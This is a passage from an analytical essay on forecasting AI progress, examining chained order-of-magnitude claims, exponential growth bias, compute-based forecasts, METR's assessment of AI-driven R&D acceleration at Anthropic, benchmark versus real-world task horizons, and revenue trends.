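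Something similar may have happened inside Anthropic. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic points out that it checked only the positive claims. Impressive claims tend to shrink when checked, because errors in the model's favour helped to make them impressive. A check of the model's apparent failures might have turned up contributions that people had missed.

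People also often say "10x" as a figure of speech for "much better", just as they say "a million times" when they mean "often". Someone who uses it this way might apply it to both a 3x gain and a 12x gain. This does no harm in conversation, but in the chain argument we treat "10x" as a measurement and raise it to a power.

Users also tend to remember the best cases. A programmer who watched AI do a day's work in 20 minutes will probably remember it for months, but may soon forget the afternoons spent correcting small mistakes. Another reader of Greenblatt's post noticed that people who have just got a new model think of the tasks that used to fill their time but now go quickly. They don't yet know which other tasks will hold them up, so they report the speedup for part of the job as if it applied to the whole, which Amdahl's law shows is a mistake.

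These biases are likely to recur with each new model, because each launch brings more loose language and vivid first impressions. Their strength varies from person to person. METR's staff, for example, had good reason to be wary and gave lower estimates.

### The opposite bias

People also err in the other direction by underestimating exponential growth, and this mistake is well documented. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponential growth in numbers or graphs and asked them to continue the pattern by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

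Later researchers found the same bias outside the laboratory. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported that the more American households underestimated compound interest, the more they tended to borrow and the less they tended to save. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff estimated that about a third of Americans ignore compounding entirely.

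METR's survey may contain an example of people underestimating growth. The median respondent thought that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. That prediction is lower than the 2.7x they would reach if the value rose by the same amount again, or the 3.1x if it rose by the same proportion. But this is weak evidence of bias, because the respondents may have had reasons to expect slower progress.

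Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, means that a forecaster shouldn't reject a large number just because it feels absurd. Few people in 1945 would have guessed that a dollar would buy trillions of times as much computation six decades later. But the bias affects people who extend a trend by intuition, not someone who multiplies 10 by 10 by 10 on a calculator. That person's answer will still be too large if the individual 10x estimates are exaggerated.

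We also cannot count on the two biases to cancel. Suppose someone hears three claims of 10x, each overstated threefold, and adds them instead of multiplying. They would expect 30x, which happens to be close to the true gain of 37x. After six such claims, they would expect 60x, but the true gain would be about 1,400x.

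## How should a forecaster read a claim of order-of-magnitude progress?

Before multiplying a series of claimed gains, a forecaster should ask six questions.

1. What quantity changed, and what is its unit?
2. Which tasks does the claim cover, and what is the new product compared with?
3. Do all the steps act on the same quantity, and does each add to the gains before it?
4. Which parts of the work did none of the steps speed up?
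5. How far off could each estimate be, and do the errors probably point the same way?
6. How much did the final result change, measured directly from start to finish?

Suppose a company says that its last three chatbots for handling complaints were each 10x better than the one before. The first answers ten times as fast, the second costs a tenth as much to run, and the third fails a tenth as often. Multiplying the three gives 1,000x. Before these improvements, the chatbot cost $1 per complaint and failed on 20% of them, and each failure cost $10 in staff time, so the average complaint cost $3. Now the chatbot costs 10 cents per complaint and fails on 2%, so the average complaint costs 30 cents. The company has cut its costs tenfold, and its customers get quicker replies. A forecaster who knows the average cost per complaint before and after doesn't need the three separate multipliers.

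Forecasts about AI rarely come with such a clean measurement at the end, so the other questions have to do more of the work.

### Forecasts that multiply inputs

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that made "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) a popular way to forecast AI. He estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027. Adding orders of magnitude means multiplying factors of ten, so he was forecasting a further gain of 1,000x to 1,000,000x.

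*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar count and explains it in footnotes. It starts with Epoch AI's estimates that training took 1.9 × 10^21 calculations for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a ratio of roughly 10,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that algorithms also became 3x more efficient each year for four years, which gives another factor of about 80. Multiplying the two factors gives about 800,000.

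They thought the factor of 80 was probably too high, because GPT-3 seems to have used few new methods and GPT-4 reportedly finished training by August 2022, too early to benefit from later ones. They reduced it to between 5x and 50x and put the total between 10^5 and 10^6. (Multiplying 10,000 by those figures gives 50,000 to 500,000, so their range is slightly high.)

This product is the factor by which someone using GPT-2's methods would have had to increase GPT-2's training computation to get a model as good as GPT-4. Nobody has measured it directly. That would require training a model with 2019 methods and five to 50 times as much computation as GPT-4 used, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay for it. The two factors may also overlap, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run.

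The product doesn't measure how much more useful GPT-4 was than GPT-2. MacAskill and Moorhouse convey that by describing what the models could do. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant almost nothing, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science, law and history. Most people would call this an enormous improvement, but the description includes no quantity that grew a millionfold.

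Citing Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's work on computer vision, they also warn that the inputs to training depend on each other. Their annual rates describe what a little more computation or a slightly better algorithm adds when both are growing, so they say we can't extrapolate performance over many orders of magnitude from gains in only one input. A bakery that doubles its ovens and flour every year can double its bread, but buying 1,000 times as many ovens and no extra flour would not let it make 1,000 times as much.

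This caution matters for the paper's own forecast of the next decade, which includes one scenario in which AI doesn't speed up research on algorithms and one in which it does.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Growth over ten years without the speedup | With the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | 4.5x | 10,000x | 10,000x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3x | 1,000x | 1,000,000,000x |
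| Computation for running models | 2.5x | 10,000x | 10,000x |

In recent years, each tenfold increase in training computation has come with about a fivefold improvement in algorithms, and that ratio stays roughly the same in the scenario without the speedup. In the scenario with the speedup, algorithms improve a million times more for the same growth in computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of self-reinforcing progress is about as likely as not, but we can infer little from past trends about what such a lopsided mix of inputs would produce.

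Multiplying the three figures for the scenario without the speedup gives 10^11, or 100 billion. This is their estimate of growth in "AI research effort", measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. The estimate depends on their assumption that ten times as much effective training compute lets a company run ten times as many copies of a model with the same ability.

One of their footnotes gives a reason to expect less. If a company uses better training to make its models smaller, halving their running cost should take four times as much effective compute. A 10^7-fold increase in effective compute would then cut that cost only about 3,200-fold, and the total would be 32 million instead of 100 billion.

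MacAskill and Moorhouse's main figure has some support from prices, which fell about 500-fold in under three years for models at least as good as GPT-3.5. They also point out that companies can use extra compute to make models smarter, which may be worth more than running extra copies, so the right answer could be above or below either total. But when one assumption changes the total by a factor of 3,000, the forecaster should show both totals.

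### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked at how quickly Anthropic's models had improved, rather than multiplying estimated inputs, and then asked how much of the change was due to AI.

METR spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the public version, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too.

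*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on the AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

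The 95% confidence interval for that figure, 1.5x to 2.8x, covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to model task difficulty. The estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

| Analysis | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| METR team's overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not be surprising) |
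| Main AECI analysis | 1.9x |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4x |

"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points per year, not models that are twice as good, but a forecaster can easily underestimate what it implies. Suppose Anthropic's old pace was 15 points a year, and five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task that a model can complete, as they roughly did on Epoch AI's public index. The old pace then gives three doublings a year, or tasks 8x as long. Doubling the pace squares that annual multiplier, giving six doublings, or tasks 64x as long.

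METR's range therefore allows very different yearly gains. On the same assumptions, 1.3 times the old pace gives about 15x a year, and three times the old pace gives 512x.

### Is AI responsible for the faster pace?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Its reasons for the 80% figure are mostly hidden, so the public has to judge that estimate from other evidence.

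In nostalgebraist's Shortform, a running thread that began in 2024, an online commenter offers a simpler explanation than AI assistance for Anthropic's faster progress. Perhaps Anthropic was just late to benefit from training models to reason. The commenter points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speedup, because coding agents were still weak then.

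The reported doublings in the pace of AI progress in 2024 and 2025 happened at different companies, and each company sped up only once. Given the objection, multiplying the two doublings to conclude that progress is now four times as fast as before would misuse the chain argument.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined in April 2026, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But METR's 80% figure is about what was keeping the pace high in October 2026. Reasoning models could have started an acceleration that AI assistance then sustained.

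Another commenter, dprkay, redrew METR's graph in several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). One version, which fits the public data quite well, has a sudden jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, followed by a pace about 1.6 times the old one. dprkay thinks the pace may have reached 2x only recently, after being closer to 1.5x for much of 2026. dprkay also notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring as a major cause, and that the apparent change in pace could be noise.

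METR acknowledges several of these problems in a list of reasons why it might be wrong, which appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. METR may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check, or to reasons why Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. It may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates have risen further recently, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

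I would not treat the central estimate as settled, but most of the alternatives still show some acceleration. A forecaster could reasonably use any figure from 1.3x to 2x for the recent change in pace, but should be less sure how much of that change came from AI.

### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic had published a slightly lower figure in August 2026. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI in its public risk report but said it had not reached a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was probably too high, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used one indicator in the private report to calculate that the pace had risen 1.97x. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying the public report "overall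 understates" the acceleration.

For a forecaster, the difference between 1.97x and 2x is negligible, especially when 1.3x and 3x are both believable. It matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at 2x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

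They could disagree about this even with identical data, because the policy uses a different baseline from METR's. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace earlier, progress could be twice METR's baseline and still fall short of the policy's threshold.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the company's conclusion that the risk was very low, because other tests supported it.

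### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it has made the researchers perhaps 10x faster. She reaches this figure in three steps.

Of the two sources of effective compute, training computation and better methods, only the methods benefit from faster researchers. Let a be the share of past progress that came from better methods, with both kinds of progress measured in orders of magnitude. To double total progress while computation grows at its old rate, the methods must improve

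1 + 1/a

times as fast as before. This is 3x if methods contributed half of past progress and 2.5x if they contributed two thirds, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5x to 3x. She widens it to between 2x and 3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour over time. She therefore estimates that the speedup requires about 10x as much labour, though she says the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

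The answer is sensitive to the exponent she assumes for labour. With her exponent of 0.5, a threefold gain in methods takes 9x as much labour, because the gain is squared. It would take about 16x with an exponent of 0.4 and about 6x with 0.6.

Cotra notes that 10x is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes this as double their earlier figure for Claude Mythos 5. But the staff voted with emoji on Slack, and METR considers the result very loose evidence. For the second quarter of 2026, Kwa had concluded only that coding agents gave researchers more than a 2x uplift, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In Greenblatt's formula, a 12x uplift would make progress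 about three times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. The agreement between the 10x and 12x figures is encouraging, but each could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Cotra writes in a subtitle that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. For the acceleration to compound, each generation of AI would have to speed up work on the next. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, so this finding is only modest reassurance that the compounding will continue.

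### Do time horizons match real work?

The writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have relied on the wrong measure. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), he compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. For both, he looks for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time.

| Company | Length of task in real use | Benchmark-based estimate, as a multiple of real use | Length the benchmarks imply |
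|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33x | About 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41x | About 6 hours |

Naam calculates the benchmark-based figures from ECI scores, using the same rule of five points per doubling. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by more than 100x.

Part of the gap probably arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer. Naam says an expert in the particular field might be as much as 10x faster. If the full 10x applies, the unexplained gap shrinks to about 3x for OpenAI and 4x for Google. As Naam acknowledges, METR and *AI 2027* had both recognised that benchmark times and real times could differ.

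The 80% standard also makes the results very sensitive to tasks that no AI could complete, such as those with unclear instructions or broken tools. If one task in ten is impossible, the AI must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Assuming a constant hazard rate, this cuts the measured horizon nearly in half. If one task in five is impossible, the AI cannot exceed 80%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this problem, and says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

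A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would matter less than it seems. If benchmarks always overstated the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of 33, they would still give the right growth rate, because the 33 would cancel when we divided one year's horizon by another's. With a doubling every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap between benchmark and real-world horizons is growing. He reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If benchmark horizons doubled every four months and real-world ones every eight, the gap would double every eight months. A forecaster who multiplied the benchmark gains would then overestimate real-world gains by more each year.

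But five months at one company is a short record, and OpenAI updated its method during the year. The tasks also aren't fixed, and researchers probably assign harder ones as AI improves, so success on one-hour tasks could stay the same even though the AI has become much better. METR's benchmark keeps its tasks the same but leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work. The ideal test would give successive models the same real research tasks, including the badly described ones.

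Naam's figures and METR's estimate for Anthropic can both be right. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and staff told it that AI mostly helps people do research rather than doing research on its own. An agent that can be trusted with only 16 minutes of work at a time could still save a researcher many hours a week, but it would not be ready to take over a months-long project.

### Extend the trend or multiply the steps?

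When a good measure of the final result exists, extending its past trend has a clear advantage over multiplying separate steps. The trend already reflects bottlenecks, overlaps between gains and the effort people shifted between tasks. A forecaster who multiplies steps has to estimate all of these, and any bias the estimates share compounds with each step.

A forecast that extends a trend fails when the trend's causes change. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute has been growing by at least 10x a year, which would give 10^10 over a decade. But they expect companies to run into limits on electricity and other resources after about another 10,000-fold increase in training computation. Allowing for this, they forecast growth of 10^7 over the decade, a thousand times less. Splitting progress into parts helped here because it showed which part would probably slow down.

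Experts can also underestimate progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. They did not multiply a chain of 10x claims, and they expected the best model to score about 13% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. The actual score was about 50%, almost four times their forecast.

It makes sense to start with the trend in the final result and use the separate improvements to look for reasons that trend might change. If multiplying the improvements gives an estimate that differs from the trend by a factor of 100, the forecaster has probably counted a gain twice, missed a bottleneck or changed the unit.

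### Revenue as a check

Forecasters can extrapolate an end result such as revenue, although revenue measures usefulness imperfectly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. When he wrote, it was growing at a rate of 8x a year in 2026.

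Todd explains that this apparent acceleration may come from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. An invented example with two companies shows the effect.

| | Company growing 3x a year | Company growing 10x a year | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
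| Start | $10 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion | |
| After one year | $30 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | 3.6x |
| After two years | $90 billion | $100 billion | $190 billion | 4.8x |
| After three years | $270 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,270 billion | 6.7x |

Growth in total revenue nearly doubled, although neither company grew faster than before. Whether the industry can keep growing faster depends on whether Anthropic can maintain its pace once it earns most of the revenue, which Todd treats as the crucial question.

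We can also compare growth in inputs with growth in revenue. Todd's revenue growth figures for 2024 and 2025 multiply to about 15x. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective compute grows 30x a year, including improvements made after the main training run. At that rate, it would have grown about 900-fold over the same two years. In that case, each tenfold increase in effective compute came with roughly a 2.5-fold increase in revenue.

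That ratio is rough, because the 30x relies on an informal estimate and revenue also grew as more people heard about AI. But someone who expects another thousandfold increase in effective compute could start by predicting about 16 times as much revenue, then ask what might make the relationship stronger or weaker than it was in those two years.
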